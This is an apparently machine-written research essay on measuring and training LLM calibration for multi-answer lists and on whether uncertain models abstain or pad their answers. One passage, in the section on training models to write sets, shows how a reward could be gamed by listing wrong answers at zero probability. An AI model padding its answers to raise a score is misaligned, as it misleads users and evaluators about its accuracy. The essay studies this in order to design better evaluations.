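The simplest way to find out how sure a model is of each answer is to ask it for probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that request several candidate answers, each with a probability. The method in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asks the model to spread its probability over all possible answers. For open-ended questions, it adds "None of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1.

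Requiring the probabilities of all answers to add up to 1 is right only for questions with one correct answer. A model that is certain Mercury and Venus are the planets without moons should give each a probability of 1, for a total of 2. If the total has to be 1, the model can give them only 0.5 each and will look unsure.

Separate probabilities can distinguish a hedge from a confident mistake. Take the earlier pair of models that both list Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, one overconfident (0.95 for every planet) and one hedging (0.95 for Mercury and Venus, 0.2 for the other two). If $q_i$ is the stated probability of answer $i$, a model expects its list to contain

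$$\sum_i (1-q_i)$$

wrong answers. The overconfident model expects 0.2 wrong answers and the hedging model expects 1.7. The actual number is 2, so the hedging model was nearly right about how much of its list was surplus.

The multi-answer Brier score turns this difference into a measure of accuracy for the probabilities. For a list of $K$ answers, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2,$$

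where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. The hedging model scores 0.02 and the overconfident one 0.45. The score ignores missed answers, so a model that listed only Mercury, with a probability of 0.95, would do better than either.

Another measure, set-level calibration error, treats a whole list as correct if at least one of its answers is. When a question can have several correct answers, the model's confidence in the list is

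$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i),$$

the probability that at least one answer is right if the answers are independent. When only one can be correct, the confidence is the sum of the probabilities. The evaluator groups lists by this confidence and compares it with the share that were correct.

The set-level measure is a poor way to detect over-prediction. The hedging model's confidence in its list is 99.8% and the overconfident model's is above 99.9%, and both lists count as correct because they include Mercury. Once one answer is nearly certain, extra answers barely change the measure, whatever probabilities the model gives them.

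Asking for probabilities could change the list, since a model that has to rate every answer may leave out the ones it is less sure of. Collecting the list first and then asking about each answer in a separate conversation is safer. The model should also rate some answers it didn't list. If it gives them the same probabilities as its surplus answers, uncertainty alone can't explain why it listed the surplus answers and left out the others.

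### Training models to write sets of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give several answers with a probability for each. They started from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The simpler of their two rewards is the number of correct answers in the list. The other subtracts the multi-answer Brier score from that number, so it also rewards accurate probabilities.

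The tests used three tasks. In the first, the model suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and history, and several may count as correct. In the second, it answers trivia questions that have one correct answer, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs have been removed. In the third, it writes short programs, and different programs can solve the same problem.

The table compares sets of three answers. The baseline model learned from single answers, so the researchers sampled it three times. The error columns compare the two rewards for models trained to write sets.

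| Task | Correct answers, trained on single answers | Correct answers, trained on sets | Error per answer, simpler reward | Error per answer, second reward | Set-level error, simpler reward | Set-level error, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Trivia | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Programs | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

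The published formula for correct answers gives a share of the set, but the values for programs are above 1, so the figures seem to be counts. If they are, the model trained with the simpler reward gave more than two wrong diagnoses in an average set of three.

Models trained on sets found more correct answers in every task. The accuracy of their first answer fell from 50% to 42% in diagnosis but rose from 29% to 49% in programming. The second reward clearly improved calibration in diagnosis and programming but hardly improved it in trivia. Puri and colleagues found that the trivia model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 1, even though on more than 70% of questions none of its answers was right. The probabilities in their sample output for a diagnosis also add up to 1, with 0.4 for tuberculosis and 0.3 each for pneumonia and bronchitis.

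These results show that training can improve a model's probabilities for several answers at once. They can't show whether uncertainty makes a model's lists longer, because the researchers fixed the length in advance. Every set in the main experiments had three answers. In a further experiment with sets of two to five diagnoses, longer sets contained more correct diagnoses, as one would expect.

The simpler reward doesn't penalize wrong answers. If the model could choose the length of its list, it would do best by listing every answer with any chance of being correct. The second reward wouldn't prevent this, because the Brier score is an average over the list. Suppose a model lists two correct answers, Mercury and Venus, each with a probability of 0.95. If it adds Earth, a wrong answer, with a probability of 0, the number of correct answers stays the same and the Brier score falls from 0.0025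 to 0.0017, so the reward rises slightly. A model could therefore over-predict on every question and still have nearly perfect calibration.

### From doubt to abstention

The calibration proposal also assumes that an uncertain model would have abstained if it hadn't lengthened its list. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that uncertainty can lead a model to abstain. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions that it had to answer, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining.

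GPT-4o got 63.7% right in the first round and declined 56.6% of the questions in the second. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it declined much better than their difficulty did. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence reduced the chance of declining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence.

To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished questions on which it had high confidence from those on which it had low confidence, then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model answered. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most.

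Not every model behaves this way. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models under five penalty conditions and found that they often mentioned uncertainty in their reasoning and then answered anyway. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a model will decline whenever it expresses doubt.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before offering the option to decline, so the option couldn't affect the measurement. The same approach would work for lists, but their models could give only one answer and so couldn't hedge by naming two.

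In *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017) showed 68 people a film of a bank robbery and asked them questions with five options. Half of the questions had no correct option, and the participants knew that this could happen. They chose whether to give one option or three, then whether to report or withhold their answer. A second experiment with 51 people used slides of a crime scene.

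People were less confident when the correct option was missing. They also chose three options more often and withheld more answers, so both behaviors increased with doubt. On questions that did have a correct option, choosing whether to give one option or three raised accuracy from 51% to 69% in the first experiment and from 45% to 72% in the second. Withholding answers then raised it only to 72% and 76%, increases that could be due to chance. Luna and Martín-Luengo conclude that the benefits of the two strategies overlap.

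This is what we would expect if longer answers and abstentions were both responses to the same doubt. It doesn't show that one replaces the other, because every participant had both choices, always in the same order. The researchers could have tested this by not letting some participants abstain and checking whether they chose three options more often.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest comparison for language models. The researchers gave models four versions of medical exam questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. They built conformal sets from the models' probabilities. Sets generally grew in the same conditions in which models abstained more, and both increases were largest with both changes. Adding the option to abstain usually affected set size more than removing facts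 did, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions.

Some of this growth may come from the option to abstain, which can itself be in the set. Machcha and colleagues also built the sets with a formula, so their experiment can't show whether a model would write a shorter list if it could abstain.

### An experiment on lists and abstention

A direct test would vary how sure the model is, whether it can decline, and how the evaluator scores its answers, while leaving the model free to choose the length of its lists. The diffraction experiment did not offer an option to decline. In *Padding to k*, about half of the lists were still too long when models could write "N/A". Neither study measured confidence.

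An evaluator can vary the model's confidence by asking each question with and without a paragraph that helps to answer it, which keeps the answer key the same. Before collecting any lists, the evaluator should measure the model's confidence in separate conversations to confirm that removing the paragraph lowers it.

A scoring rule that adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each wrong answer discourages surplus answers, but it can't be used to test whether models give them instead of abstaining. If a model has to answer and no candidate is more likely right than wrong, its best option is to name only the most likely one, so being unable to decline gives it no reason to write a longer list.

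F1 rewards hedging. The evaluator could score responses by F1 alone in half of the conditions, and in the other half also deduct 0.6 points for every question the model answers. Declining would score zero under both rules. The next table shows the best responses for a sure model and an unsure model to a question with one correct answer. The sure model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the unsure model gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

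| Model's state | Can it decline? | F1 only | F1 minus 0.6 for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | No | One answer | One answer |
| Sure | Yes | One answer | One answer |
| Unsure | No | Two answers | Two answers |
| Unsure | Yes | Two answers | Declines |

The unsure model's best list has an expected F1 of 0.47, which makes it worth giving when there is no penalty for answering but not when the penalty is 0.6. A model should therefore switch from an inflated list to declining only when it is unsure, is allowed to decline and is penalized for answering. A model with a fixed habit of giving long lists would give equally long ones in all eight conditions. A model that is confident in its wrong answers would keep listing them even when it could decline.

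Real models may not follow the table. Under F1 alone, a list always has a higher expected score than declining. If unsure models still declined instead of padding their lists, that would be strong evidence for the proposal. It would mean that they had padded their lists only because they had no way to decline.

The main result would be whether the model, once it can decline, abstains more often on the questions where it had over-predicted than on the others. Suppose a model answers 200 hard questions under the rule with the deduction, and over-predicts on 80 of them when it has to answer. When it can decline, it abstains on 48 of those 80 (60%) and on 18 of the other 120 (15%), a difference of 45 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12.

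The over-prediction rate alone can't show whether a longer list means an uncertain model. If the model had instead abstained on 26 of the 80 questions and 40 of the 120, the total number of abstentions would be the same and the over-prediction rate would still fall, even though the model would be declining about a third of the questions in each group, whether or not it had padded its list for them.

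When wrong answers are penalized more heavily, some padded lists should become shorter, not empty. A model that lists Mercury and Venus with high confidence and Earth and Mars with low confidence should drop only the last two. The evaluator should count these shortened lists separately, since they are partial abstentions that a count of empty lists would miss.

The option to decline also needs a control. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to a question can cause abstention by itself. Replacing "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word had a similar effect, which suggests that models were partly reacting to the presence of another option. Adding a meaningless option to the prompt instead would show how much of the change comes from having an extra option.

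Wording can matter more than the size of a penalty. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and let models choose one of the remaining options or abstain. On questions that each model had consistently answered correctly with all the options present, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time when told that there might be no valid option, and 23.5% of the time when told only about the penalty. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rates were 9.1% and 31.2%.

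Changing the penalty from half a point to two points hardly affected any of the six models tested. This isn't strong evidence that models ignore penalties, because with four points for a correct answer, the change only raises the confidence needed to answer from 11% to 33%, and a model that knows none of the options is correct should abstain in either case. An experiment on lists would need scoring rules that differ more in what they reward, and several wordings of each rule.

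Finally, the evaluator should run each condition at least twice. Even when the prompt stays the same, the model will change the length of some lists, and it will answer some questions in one run but decline them in another. Only differences between conditions that exceed this variation would show that the option to decline had replaced the surplus answers.
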